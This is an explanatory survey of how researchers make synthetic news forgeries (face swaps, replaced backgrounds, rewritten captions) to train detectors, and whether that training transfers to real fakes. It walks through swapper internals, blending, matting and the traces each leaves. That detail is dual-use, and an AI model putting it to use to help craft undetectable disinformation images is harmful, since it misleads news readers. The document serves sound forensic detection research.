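# Face Swaps, Replaced Backgrounds and Rewritten Captions in News Images: How Forgeries Are Made to Train Detectors, and Whether the Training Transfers

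## Altered news pictures and how a detector is trained on them

News organisations publish most photographs with a caption, and a forger can falsify either one. To catch such forgeries, researchers build programs called detectors, which take a photograph and its caption (a news pair) and judge whether someone has altered them. Some detectors also mark the altered region of the picture or the altered words of the caption, which researchers call grounding. A detector needs many thousands of training examples labelled with the right answer. Researchers make most of these examples themselves by using software to alter real news photographs and captions, and the results are called synthetic forgeries. Circulating forgeries are those that people outside the research made and put before the public. Detectors get high scores in the literature, but it is much less certain how well those trained on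 synthetic forgeries recognise circulating ones.

In an invented example, a news photograph shows a woman speaking at a lectern on a quay, with a white ferry behind her. The caption reads "Mayor Nora Tesch opens the new ferry terminal in Port Calder on Tuesday." A face swap gives the woman another politician's face but keeps the tilt of the head, the half-open mouth and the light from the left, so that a different person seems to have opened the terminal. A background replacement keeps Tesch but replaces the quay with a flooded street. A rewritten caption changes only the words, for example to "Mayor Nora Tesch defends the delayed ferry terminal in Port Calder on Tuesday." Forgers can also combine edits. If they swap in the face of a Senator Dina Holm and change the caption to say that Holm opens the terminal, the result is an aligned forgery, in which picture and text agree and a reader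 who compares them finds nothing wrong.

Two other kinds of false picture need no editing of a photograph. In an out-of-context pair, the untouched picture from the quay runs beside a caption about some other event, such as Tesch's resignation a year later. This is still the most common form of visual misinformation, although *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) notes a rapid rise in AI-generated content. In a wholly generated picture, a model produces the whole scene, including the mayor, the lectern and the ferry. Classifications differ on where to put generated pictures. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fact-checked misinformation, counts them as one form of content manipulation, while *Cultivating Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Multimodal Manipulation Detection* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives background replacement and full generation separate labels.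 The finer division is more useful here because the evidence in the pixels differs. An edited photograph has a border between what the camera recorded and what the software made, which a generated picture lacks, and an out-of-context photograph need not contain any edited pixels.

### Why researchers make their own forgeries

For each hand-made forgery, somebody has to edit the picture convincingly and somebody has to outline the edited area pixel by pixel. Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Webly-Supervised Image Manipulation Localization via Category-Aware Auto-Annotation*, attribute the tiny size of hand-made collections to this effort. IMD20, a set of manipulated images scraped from the internet, holds 2,010 pictures according to *TrainFors* (2023), few enough that a large network can come close to memorising them.

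Many real cases exist. Most datasets of misleading posts with pictures draw on fact-checkers' archives, according to *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026). But fact-checkers explain why a picture misleads and have no reason to outline the edited pixels. Often nobody has the unedited original either, so any outline would be a guess.

Web forums where people post a photograph for others to edit often hold the original and the forgery in the same thread. *M^3* (2024) took part of its dataset from one such forum, Baidu PS Bar. It treated the first picture in each thread as the original, subtracted it from the later ones, and took the pixels that differed to be the edited region. The resulting outline can be wrong because every upload and save compresses the picture again, which changes pixels slightly all over the frame, and because the first picture in a thread is not always an original.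 *M^3* discarded any outline that covered more than 70% or less than 1% of the picture, and ended with 11,069 forgeries. Subtraction also fails when the only available original is the photograph from which the forger cut an object, because the rest of that photograph has nothing in common with the forgery.

Qu and colleagues built a much larger collection, of 246,212 hand-forged web images, by training a model to draw the outlines from each forgery and its original. Collected forgeries are therefore no longer scarce, but those with exact labels still are, because these outlines are a model's estimates, filtered by an automatic quality score. The images are also not news pairs. For those, Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, found only small sets of human-made fakes and sets of out-of-context pairs, both labelled only as real or fake.

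A researcher who makes a forgery has the original picture and knows which region the software was told to change, so the label needs no separate annotation. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues, 2026) defines the label as a mask M, a grid the size of the picture in which M(i, j) = 1 if someone manipulated the pixel at row i and column j, and 0 if the pixel is authentic. Captions are labelled the same way, with a 1 or a 0 for each word. The dataset *Impostor* (2026) contains 100,000 samples, each with the altered picture, its source, the mask and a record of how the software generated the edit.

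The drawback, Qu and colleagues warn, is that synthetic forgeries often differ substantially from real ones. Dufour and colleagues likewise write that the out-of-context pairs researchers produce by shuffling captions "lack the intent and bespoke curation seen in authentic samples".

### The genuine pairs

Every synthetic forgery in this field starts from a genuine picture and its caption, and most of these pairs come from three collections originally built for other purposes. *Visual News* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gathered 1,080,595 images with their captions and articles to teach software to write news captions. The Guardian contributed 602,572 of the images, and the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post supplied the rest. *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images* (Biten, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) collected 466,000 pictures from the New York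 Times of 2010 to 2018 for the same purpose. It released only the pictures' web addresses, but a year later *Transform and Tell* (2020) could still download 99.2% of them. *N24News* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2021), built to sort articles by topic, is much smaller. It contains 61,218 New York Times articles of 2010 to 2020, each with one picture and its caption, from 24 sections.

News captions are useful for making training forgeries because they are specific. In Biten and colleagues' GoodNews collection, 95% of captions contain at least one named person, place, organisation or date, so there is nearly always a checkable fact to falsify. But outlets write captions differently. Liu and colleagues found an average of 22.5 words at the Guardian against 14.2 at the BBC, and 0.84 personal names per caption at USA Today against 0.46 at the BBC. When they trained a simple caption-writing model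 on USA Today alone, it did worse on each of the other three outlets. A detector could likewise learn the style of the outlet it was trained on.

Some photographs may well also appear in both GoodNews and N24News, which draw on the same newspaper over overlapping years. *The Coherence Trap* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pools all three collections and reports a total of over 2.1 million pairs, but the collections' own counts add up to about 1.6 million.

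### How the models learn

Researchers divide their labelled pairs into a training set, from which the detector learns, and a test set, which they hold back to evaluate it. During training, the detector gives each pair a score, and an algorithm compares that score with the label and slightly adjusts the detector's internal numbers to bring later scores closer to the labels. If the genuine picture of Mayor Tesch were in the training set and its face-swapped version in the test set, the detector might respond to the familiar quay and ferry rather than to the forgery. *Impostor* therefore keeps each source picture and all its edits in the same set.

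Even a clean split between training and test images provides only a narrow test, because the same people made the forgeries in both sets with the same tools. Transfer means that a detector stays accurate on forgeries from a different source or process, and measuring it requires a test set from elsewhere.

To compare a photograph with a sentence, a network first turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that things with similar meanings get similar lists. CLIP, a widely used model, learned from 400 million pictures on the web and their accompanying texts. Training moved each picture's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts. The embedding of the photograph on the quay should therefore be closer to that of "opens a ferry terminal" than to that of "visits a flooded street". A detector can treat a large distance between picture and caption as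 a warning sign, although Zhang and colleagues point out that this does not help against aligned forgeries, where the two match.

The forging tools are also trained models. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. One generates pictures, the other is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves through the other's mistakes. Shao and colleagues used GAN-based tools to change facial expressions. A diffusion model is trained to remove random noise that has been added to photographs. To make a picture, it starts from noise alone and removes it in many steps, usually guided by a written description. It can also fill in a chosen region of a photograph to match the rest, which is called inpainting. Nichols and colleagues used inpainting on pictures from VisualNews. A multimodal language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Zhang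 and colleagues gave one a face-swapped photograph and the new person's name, and it produced a matching caption.

### Genuine pictures with the wrong captions

Before anyone edited news photographs and captions together at scale, researchers studied out-of-context pairs of pictures and captions, which they called image repurposing. For *Multimedia Semantic Integrity Assessment Using Joint Embedding Of Images And Text*, Jaiswal, Sabir and colleagues (2017) collected 239,968 captioned pictures from the photo site Flickr. In the validation and test portions, they gave half the pictures a caption from another picture chosen at random. Three members of the team soon thought these mismatches were too easy to spot. In *Deep Multimodal Image-Repurposing Detection*, Sabir, AbdAlmageed and colleagues (2018) gave the example of a picture of an elephant with a caption about a dining table. For their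 next dataset, they kept the original captions but replaced the name of a person, place or organisation in 28,976 of 57,940 cases.

A model can sometimes detect swapped names without seeing the picture. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) examined TamperedNews, a later dataset of articles with exchanged names, in which a system sees a picture and must choose the genuine article from two. A language model trained only on the names chose correctly 90% of the time on one portion of the dataset, compared with 93% for the original system, which also had the pictures. On another portion, the names-only model scored 96% and the original system 76%. The swapped names evidently did not fit together naturally, and a model could learn this from the text alone. A feature that separates real from fake in one dataset but not in general is called a shortcut, and a detector that relies on one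 can still score very well on that dataset.

Luo and colleagues responded with a dataset of unedited pictures and captions from VisualNews. Each caption appears once with its own picture and once with a wrong one, so a model cannot tell from the caption alone whether the pair is genuine. When the wrong pictures were chosen at random, CLIP picked the true picture out of five 97% of the time. The team therefore searched for pictures whose embedding lay close to the caption's, pictures of the same person on another occasion, or pictures of the same type of place. They then filtered the results until CLIP preferred the genuine picture in only half of the cases. A model that saw only the pictures scored between 50% and 55%, close to chance.

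Out-of-context pairs and rewritten captions can overlap. Shao and colleagues pair a photograph with a different genuine caption about the same person and label the result a text manipulation, although Luo and colleagues would call much the same thing out of context.

### How researchers score a detector

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, depends heavily on the mix of manipulated and unmanipulated pictures. In the news portion of the dataset by Nichols and colleagues, 271,527 of 311,989 pictures are manipulated, so a program that always answered "manipulated" would be 87% accurate.

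Precision and recall are more informative. Suppose a test set has 200 altered pairs and 800 genuine ones, and a detector flags 250 pairs, of which 150 are altered.

- Precision is the share of flagged pairs that deserved it: 150/250 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of altered pairs that the detector found: 150/200 = 0.75.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. It is high only when both are.

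Accuracy in this example is 0.85, which makes the detector seem better than it is. F1 for the genuine pairs is 0.90, and the average of the F1 scores for the two classes is 0.78. This average can hide poor performance on one class, so it matters which F1 a paper reports. For several types of forgery, Shao and colleagues report both an average F1 over the types and a single F1 for all decisions pooled.

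Their experiments also show why recall alone is misleading. A stripped-down version of their model, trained only on the real-or-fake label, found 79% of the altered words in captions, compared with 68% for the full model. But it marked words almost indiscriminately, so its precision was 16%, while the full model's was 75%.

All these figures require a threshold, the score above which the detector calls a pair altered. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered pair scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two altered pairs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine pairs score 0.6 and 0.1, the altered pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so AUC is 0.75. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high on pictures from a new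 source even when the detector misses most forgeries at the old threshold.

Average precision also uses the ranking. It is the mean of the precision values at each altered pair, counting down from the highest score. In the same example, the altered pairs rank first and third, where precision is 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision is the average of these scores across types of forgery, such as face swap or rewritten caption.

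Grounding in pictures is usually measured by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the swapped face lies in a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the score is 8,000/12,000 ≈ 0.67. Shao and colleagues report the mean score over all test pictures, as well as the share of pictures that score above 0.5 and the share above 0.75. The example would count toward only the first share.

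## How a face is swapped in a news photograph

A face swap combines two pictures. The target is the news photograph the forger alters, and the source is a portrait of the person whose identity goes into it. In the invented forgery on the quay, the photograph of Mayor Tesch is the target and a headshot of Senator Holm is the source.

The first deepfake programs could do this only for people they had been trained on. They used one encoder, a network that compresses a face into a short code, and two decoders, each of which rebuilt one particular person's face from the code. To swap a face, the program encoded the target's face and rebuilt it with the other person's decoder. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also tests 14 swappers, points out that every pair of people needs its own round of training. Nobody could fill a training set with tens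 of thousands of different faces that way. Later programs accept any source and any target. They extract a description of the source's identity and insert it into the target while editing. *NullSwap* (2025) calls SimSwap a milestone among these programs.

### Finding and straightening the face

A detection network first draws a rectangle around each face in the photograph. If there were several, Shao and colleagues altered the largest, which is usually the main subject's. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose a face at random for the expression edits in *Beyond Artificial Misalignment*.

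A landmark detector then finds fixed points such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the edges of the mouth. The program compares these points with those of a standard upright face and calculates the rotation, enlargement and shift that bring the two sets closest together. Each point p moves to

p′ = sRp + t

where s is the enlargement, R the rotation and t the shift. All points move by the same rule, so the proportions of the face do not change. The program cuts out a square around the straightened face and resizes it to the size that the swapper works at. That is 224 × 224 pixels for SimSwap, 512 × 512 for InfoSwap and 1024 × 1024 for e4s, the three swappers behind the main training sets of altered news pairs. It also stores s, R and t, because it has to reverse the operation at the end.

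### How SimSwap inserts an identity

A face-recognition network turns the source portrait into an embedding, typically of 512 numbers. The network has been trained to give similar embeddings to different photographs of the same person, whatever the pose or lighting. Researchers measure the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. Holm's embedding therefore contains much of what distinguishes Holm from other people and little about the expression in the portrait.

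The target crop goes through an encoder that produces features. These are a stack of grids, called channels, and each channel records how strongly some visual pattern occurs at each place in the face. *SimSwap* (2021) inserts the source's identity at this stage, using an operation called adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN. For one channel F and identity embedding v,

AdaIN(F, v) = σ(v) × (F − mean(F)) / sd(F) + μ(v)

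SimSwap calculates the mean and standard deviation (sd) over all positions in the channel. A small trained layer calculates σ(v) and μ(v) from the embedding. If a channel has the values 2, 2, 6 and 6 at four positions, its mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1, −1, 1 and 1. If σ(v) = 3 and μ(v) = 10, multiplying by 3 and adding 10 gives 7, 7, 13 and 13. The high values stay in the same positions, which helps preserve the open mouth and the turn of the head, but the channel's level and spread now come from the source. SimSwap repeats the operation in several blocks, and a decoder then turns the features back into a picture.

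An identity embedding never isolates identity perfectly. Because AdaIN applies the same scale and shift at every position in a channel, any hairstyle or lighting the embedding has picked up from the source portrait affects the whole face.

Training such a network is awkward because there is no correct answer to compare the output with. Nobody has a photograph of Holm at that lectern with Tesch's exact expression. SimSwap's training instead combines several penalties, or losses. One is the identity loss, 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the result and the source. On its own it would let the expression drift. A second loss therefore compares the result with the target by way of the discriminator, the network in a GAN that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones:

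L = Σ (1/Nᵢ) × ‖Dᵢ(result) − Dᵢ(target)‖₁, summed over layers i = m to M

Dᵢ is the output of the discriminator's layer i, Nᵢ is how many numbers that output contains, M is the last layer used, and the double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. Ordinary feature matching starts at the first layer. The early layers respond to fine texture, and a result that matched the target there would also keep much of the target's identity. SimSwap therefore starts at a deeper layer m, where the features have more to do with pose and expression, and the loss is called weak feature matching because it skips the early layers. In the test by Li and colleagues, SimSwap had the lowest pose error of all 14 swappers, which is consistent with a design that puts so much weight on the target's attributes.

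### How InfoSwap and e4s keep the old identity out

Face-swapping programs often produce a face that resembles both people but looks like a third person. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Disentanglement for Identity Swapping*, attribute this to the features taken from the original face, which contain that person's identity as well as the pose and expression. Their program, InfoSwap, tries to separate identity from pose and expression before combining the two faces. They built it partly to supply better training material for forgery detectors.

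InfoSwap takes the internal features R from the first ten layers of a face-recognition network. For each feature, a small added network predicts a number λ between 0 and 1, and the program mixes the feature with random noise ε of the same mean and spread:

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

A feature with a weight λ of 1 passes unchanged, while one with a weight of 0 is replaced by noise, which contains no information about the face. Training penalises both the amount of information that gets through, measured in bits, and any loss in the ability to recognise the person. The total penalty is lowest when λ is high only for features that matter for identity. This trade-off is called the information bottleneck. For the target, InfoSwap reverses the weights, so that noise replaces the features that carry identity and the rest remain.

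A further loss makes the swapped face more similar to the source and controls its similarity to the target. Two strangers already resemble each other slightly, so Gao and colleagues aim for the similarity that the source had to the target before the swap, rather than zero. On FaceForensics++, a benchmark built from 1,000 YouTube videos, InfoSwap's results had a mean cosine similarity of 0.63 to the source and 0.077 to the target, against 0.067 between the unaltered sources and targets. FaceShifter, a swapper from 2020, scored 0.53 and 0.31, so its faces retained a good deal of the target's identity. When Gao and colleagues replaced their identity loss with an ordinary one, InfoSwap's similarity to the target rose to 0.24.

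The third swapper, e4s, starts with the source face, whereas SimSwap and InfoSwap edit the target's features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Grained Face Swapping via Regional GAN Inversion*, first use a separate animation model to give the source face the target's pose and expression, then treat the swap as an exchange of facial parts.

The generator in e4s is StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed faces from numerical codes. GAN inversion finds the code that makes the generator reproduce a given photograph. Ordinary inversion finds codes for the face as a whole, which makes it hard to change a nose without changing the cheeks. Liu and colleagues divide each face into 12 regions, such as eyebrows, lips, skin, hair and glasses, and find codes for each region separately. The encoder averages its features over each region's pixels at several scales, and a small network turns those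 averages into the codes. This separates texture, which is stored in the codes, from shape, which is stored in an outline map of the regions.

For the swap, the program gives the target the source's codes for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth, lips, skin, neck and ears. It also assembles a new outline map from the target's background and neck, the animated source's inner face, and the target's hair, glasses, ears and earrings. Where the pieces leave a gap, for instance where a fringe covered the source's forehead, the program labels the gap as skin and the generator fills it in. StyleGAN then draws the face, using each region's codes only inside that region's outline. This lets e4s handle glasses and hair in front of the face without a separate repair network.

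This design also transfers the source's skin colour, which Liu and colleagues regard as part of identity, whereas most swappers keep the target's. But the codes do not separate skin colour from illumination, so a face taken from a studio head-shot can have the wrong lighting for the quay. A longer version, *E4S* (2023), adds one network that transfers the target's lighting to the new face and another that preserves the source's face shape.

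The published scores do not establish which of these swappers is best. In their own test on 500 pairs of celebrity portraits, Liu and colleagues searched all the source faces for the one most similar to each result. They found the right one for 38% of e4s's results and 12% of SimSwap's. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of search on frames from phone videos and got 81% for e4s, which they list as RGISwap, and 90% for SimSwap. The percentages depend on the pictures and the pool of candidates, which could explain why they are higher in the second test, but the ranking of the two swappers also reversed. InfoSwap's 99.7% on FaceForensics++ comes from another test, and Li and colleagues did not include InfoSwap in theirs.

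### What diffusion models change

A diffusion swapper produces the new face by removing noise, guided by the source's identity and by information about the target, such as its landmarks. Many of these programs treat the swap as inpainting and leave the picture around the face unchanged. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage when the background must stay intact.

The identity loss is harder to apply to a diffusion network, which in normal training predicts the noise for a single step. The half-cleaned picture at that step is a poor input for face recognition. *Realistic and Efficient Face Swapping* (2024), which introduced a swapper called REFace, estimates the finished face at each of several steps and adds up the identity errors. *DreamID* (2025) uses a model that produces the whole face in one step, so it can apply the identity loss directly to the output. DreamID's training also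 has a correct answer to compare the output with, which SimSwap's lacked. It starts with two photographs of the same person, A₁ and A₂, and swaps a stranger's face into A₂ to make an artificial target. Swapping the face from A₁ into that target should give back A₂, and the training penalises the squared difference between the result and A₂, pixel by pixel.

Swappers also differ in how they feed the identity into the network. According to *CA-IDD* (2026), an early diffusion swapper called DiffFace attaches the identity embedding to the network's other inputs, and REFace applies it to the whole face at once, much as AdaIN does. CA-IDD uses cross-attention, in which the network calculates for each position how much weight to give each part of the identity information. The areas around the eyes and around the chin can therefore use different parts of that information.

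Li and colleagues ran two diffusion swappers, DiffSwap and Face-Adapter, on the same pictures as the older types. The table shows them beside SimSwap, e4s and InsightFace, an openly available GAN-based swapper. Identity is the share of results whose most similar source face belonged to the right person. The pose and expression errors are the distances between estimates for the result and the target. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures realism by comparing the statistics of image features in generated pictures with those in real ones. A lower FID is better. The second identity column gives results for pairs in which source and target differed in pose, expression or lighting. The other columns are for pairs filmed under ordinary conditions.

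| Swapper | Type | Identity | Identity, differing conditions | Pose error | Expression error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSwap | GAN | 90.0% | 81.5% | 2.14 | 2.43 | 21.8 |
| InsightFace | GAN | 96.9% | 95.1% | 2.84 | 2.64 | 30.5 |
| e4s | StyleGAN | 80.8% | 63.0% | 4.00 | 3.41 | 18.8 |
| DiffSwap | diffusion | 15.6% | 14.4% | 3.67 | 2.88 | 96.6 |
| Face-Adapter | diffusion | 95.5% | 88.8% | 4.38 | 2.95 | 23.8 |

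Li and colleagues' measurements do not support the claim in their introduction that diffusion gives the best realism and identity preservation. InsightFace led on identity, and e4s had the lowest FID of the 14 methods tested. Of the diffusion methods, Face-Adapter came close on both measures but had twice SimSwap's pose error, and DiffSwap mostly failed to transfer the identity. These two date from 2023 and 2024, so the test does not cover REFace or anything newer. *CA-IDD* compares its method with older GAN swappers, but it takes their FID scores from the original publications instead of running them on the same pictures, so the comparison is weak evidence of an improvement.

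FID depends on the set of pictures, and a good score does not rule out a visible seam in an individual picture. SimSwap's FID improved from 21.8 to 7.9 in the test with differing conditions, even though Li and colleagues saw more distorted mouths and visible seams across the methods in that test.

Diffusion has not removed the conflict between identity and expression either. *VFace* (2026), which adapts a diffusion swapper to video without further training, still describes a critical trade-off between them. Li and colleagues illustrate the reason with an extreme case. A program that returned the target photograph unchanged would have almost no pose or expression error, but it would not have swapped the face.

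### Changing the expression instead

The main training sets contain both face swaps and expression edits, which keep the same person but change, for example, a smile to a scowl. The two usual tools for expression edits, StyleCLIP and HFGI, also work on StyleGAN codes. StyleCLIP takes a short description, such as "angry face", and uses CLIP to find a change in the code that brings the generated face closer to that description. Inversion never reproduces a photograph exactly, so HFGI calculates what the reconstruction is missing, such as an earring or a background detail, and feeds it into the generator along with the edited code.

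Shao and colleagues identified the expression in each photograph with a classifier, used one of the two tools to change it to the opposite emotion, and pasted the edited face back into the picture. Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the edits and also changed some people's apparent age. Expression edits go through the same cropping and pasting as swaps, so they can leave many of the same traces.

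### Putting the face back

The swapper's output is still an upright square, so the program rotates, shrinks and shifts it back using the stored values. It then combines the new face with the original photograph, pixel by pixel:

result = mask × new face + (1 − mask) × original

The mask is 1 inside the face and 0 outside it, and it usually falls gradually across a narrow band at the edge. (The label mask that a detector learns from has no such band.) If the new face has a brightness of 180 and the original 140, mask values of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 give 180, 170, 160, 150 and 140. Without the band, the brightness would jump by 40. Programs can draw the mask from the landmarks or from a map of the facial regions, or have a network predict it, as *MobileFaceSwap* (2022) does with a module small enough for a phone.

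Blending can leave visible flaws. Li and colleagues found seams at the edge of the face and mismatched skin tones. Gao and colleagues note that programs that generate only the inner face and blend it in can score well on expression but risk inconsistency where the inner face meets the rest of the image.

Even an invisible blend changes the noise in a picture, the slight random variation that every camera adds from pixel to pixel. Suppose the noise in the new face and the noise in the original are independent, each with a standard deviation of 4 brightness levels. A blend with mask value m then has noise of 4 × √(m² + (1 − m)²), which is 4 where m is 0 or 1 but only 2.8 where m is 0.5. A faint ring of smoother pixels therefore surrounds the face even if the colours match perfectly. Face X-ray and self-blended images, two approaches to training detectors, focus on the traces of blending.

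### A small face in a crowd

Differences in resolution, noise and compression are easiest to follow in an example. A press photograph of a crowd measures 1,200 × 800 pixels, and the square that the program cuts out around one face measures 60 × 60. The swappers enlarge it to their working size:

| Swapper | Working size | Enlargement per side | Working pixels per original pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
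| SimSwap | 224 × 224 | 3.7 times | 14 |
| InfoSwap | 512 × 512 | 8.5 times | 73 |
| e4s | 1024 × 1024 | 17.1 times | 291 |

Enlarging the crop adds no information, because the new pixels are interpolated from the original 3,600. But these swappers were trained on much larger portraits, and they can generate eyelashes and skin texture that the camera did not record at this distance. The program then shrinks the new face back to 60 × 60 pixels. The eyes and the outline of the mouth may be crisper than those of the people on either side, who are slightly out of focus.

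Shrinking a face generated by SimSwap reduces its noise, because it averages about 14 generated pixels into one. If the pixels' random variation were independent, with a standard deviation of 4, averaging would reduce it to 4/√14, or about 1.1, while the neighbouring faces would still have the camera's 4. Generated pixels are not really independent, so the actual drop is smaller, but the new face can still have too little noise for its surroundings.

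In a close-up, the resolution mismatch is reversed. If the face crop is 900 pixels wide, SimSwap has to shrink it to 224 pixels and then enlarge the result fourfold, which leaves the new face softer than the hair and collar around it. A detector that learned from close-ups to treat a soft face as forged would fail on the crowd picture.

Compression leaves another difference. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each. The crowd photograph had normally been compressed this way once before the forger opened it. Saving the forgery compresses the untouched parts a second time along the same grid, but rotating and resizing the face have disrupted any earlier block pattern there. The 60-pixel crop spans only eight or nine blocks in each direction, which leaves little data for measuring the difference, and a social media platform may well compress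 the whole picture again. Shao and colleagues imitated these effects by applying compression, blur and similar disturbances at random to half of their collection.

Some traces come from the generator rather than the pasting. Enlarging a grid inside a network can leave faint repeating patterns, and StyleGAN doubles a 4 × 4 grid until it reaches 1024 × 1024. Shao and colleagues list such patterns among the cues that earlier deepfake detectors used. Most of these patterns disappear in the crowd picture, because a 60-pixel image cannot show a pattern that repeats more often than every two pixels. That limit corresponds to about 34 pixels at e4s's working size and 7 at SimSwap's. The blended edge and the difference in noise are more likely to survive, and they depend less on which program generated the face.

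A detector may not be able to use them, because the altered square makes up less than 0.4% of the photograph. If the detector first shrinks the picture to a width of 256 pixels, as image networks often require, the square will be only 13 pixels wide.

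## How the background behind a person is replaced

A background replacement changes nearly everything in a photograph except the person, whereas a face swap changes only a small part. To move Mayor Tesch from the quay to a flooded street, a forger can cut out the figure and paste it onto a photograph of such a street, or have a diffusion model fill in a new scene around the figure. The forger can also give a written instruction to an editing program, which then redraws the whole picture. The method determines how much of the original image of Tesch remains, and therefore what a detector can find.

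### Cutting the figure out

A segmentation network assigns every pixel to an object or a part of the scene. The result is a mask with the value 1 on Tesch and 0 elsewhere, which is good enough for a coat sleeve but not for hair. A strand of hair is often narrower than a pixel, so the camera mixes its light with light from whatever lies behind it:

I = αF + (1 − α)B

Here I is the brightness the camera records, F the brightness of the person, B that of the background, and α the share of the pixel that the person covers. Matting means estimating α for every pixel. The problem has no unique solution, because each colour pixel gives three equations (one each for red, green and blue) with seven unknowns (α and three values each for F and B). Matting programs therefore need more information, such as a plain green screen behind the person, a rough sketch marking areas that are certainly person or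 certainly background, or training on cut-outs with known α.

Suppose that hair with a brightness of 40 covers 60% of a pixel, and sky with a brightness of 200 fills the rest. The camera records 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 200 = 104. If the sky is replaced with a street that has a brightness of 60 at that pixel, the correct value is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48. A program that treats the recorded 104 as pure hair gets 0.6 × 104 + 0.4 × 60 ≈ 86. The pixel is about 38 levels too bright because it still contains light from the old sky, and a row of such pixels forms a bright fringe around the head.

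The excess is α(1 − α)(B − F), where α is the fraction of the pixel that hair covers, B is the brightness of the old background and F is the brightness of the hair. It does not depend on the new background, and it is largest where hair covers half the pixel. An examiner who finds a bright fringe can therefore infer that the old background was brighter than the hair.

A more careful program first calculates the colour of the hair alone, F = (104 − 0.4 × 200)/0.6 = 40, and then mixes it with the new street. This works only if α is right. If the program estimates 0.7 instead of 0.6, the finished edge pixel has a brightness of 62, which is 14 levels too bright, and if it estimates 0.5, the result is 34, which is 14 levels too dark.

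The figure may also have the wrong overall colour, for example if Tesch stood in warm sunlight and the street is grey. Colour harmonisation corrects this. A simple program shifts and stretches the figure's colours until their mean and spread match those of the scene, which is the same arithmetic that SimSwap applies to its features. Other programs use a network trained to restore the original colours of real photographs in which one object has been recoloured. Harmonisation changes the values of most of the person's pixels, but it leaves the shape of the face, the expression and much of the camera's noise in place.

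### Light, perspective and focus

Harmonisation cannot move shadows, so if the sun lit Tesch from the left and the street from the right, the shading on the face will not match the shadows on the ground. The figure also casts no shadow in its new surroundings unless the forger adds one, and on a flooded street it would need a reflection too.

Perspective can also reveal a pasted figure. On flat ground, the horizon crosses every standing person at the height of the camera. If the photographer took Tesch's picture from eye level, the horizon should pass through Tesch's eyes. In a street scene photographed from one metre above the ground, it passes through everybody's hips. If a forger pastes Tesch into that scene at the right size, the figure's perspective won't match the street's, because the two were photographed from different heights.

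A lens focuses at one distance and blurs whatever is nearer or farther. An 85-millimetre lens at f/2.8 on a full-frame camera (one with a sensor 36 millimetres wide), focused on Tesch 3 metres away, blurs a point on a ferry 20 metres away into a disc about 25 pixels wide in a picture 1,200 pixels wide. A smaller aperture would keep both Tesch and the street behind in focus, so a sharp background is not suspicious in itself. But if a bystander just behind Tesch is soft and the far end of the street is crisp, no ordinary single exposure could have produced the picture. The pavement at Tesch's feet should also be about as sharp as the shoes.

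These contradictions extend over large parts of the picture, so shrinking and compression damage them less than they damage noise. To use them, however, a detector has to compare distant parts of the scene, not just look for local oddities.

### Filling in a scene around the figure

To replace a background by inpainting, the forger masks off the person and has a diffusion model generate everything else. *Blended Diffusion for Text Driven Editing of Natural Images* (2022) applied this method directly to pixels and listed background replacement among its uses, but it took about 25 minutes per picture. Avrahami, Fried and Lischinski (2022), in *Blended Latent Diffusion*, made the method roughly ten times faster by working on a compressed version of the photograph.

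An autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together, does the compression. The encoder turns a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called latents, and the decoder turns the latents back into a picture. The grid has an eighth of the picture's width and height, so each cell represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels, which has 192 colour values. Older models in the widely used, openly available Stable Diffusion family store four numbers per cell, and the newer FLUX.1 stores 16.

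The program encodes the photograph as z₀ and shrinks the mask m to the size of the grid. The mask is 1 where the scene should change and 0 on the person. The program then adds noise to z₀ and removes it again in many steps. At step t it calculates

new = denoise(z, text, t)

kept = a × z₀ + b × noise, where a² + b² = 1

z ← m × new + (1 − m) × kept

The text is a description such as "a flooded street". The denoising in the first line changes the entire grid, including the cells that show Tesch. The third line replaces those cells with the original ones, noised to the same level as the rest of the grid at that step. For example, if an original cell has the value 0.5, a is 0.8, b is 0.6 and the random draw is 1, the noised value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. The noise has to match because the network was trained to clean pictures that are equally noisy everywhere. Over the steps, a rises to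 1 and b falls to 0, so at the end Tesch's cells have exactly the values the encoder gave them.

According to Avrahami and colleagues, the mixture may not be coherent right after the third line, but the next denoising step makes it coherent. The method therefore needs enough steps. *InverFill* (2026) shows that it fails with SDXL-Turbo, a fast model that uses only four steps.

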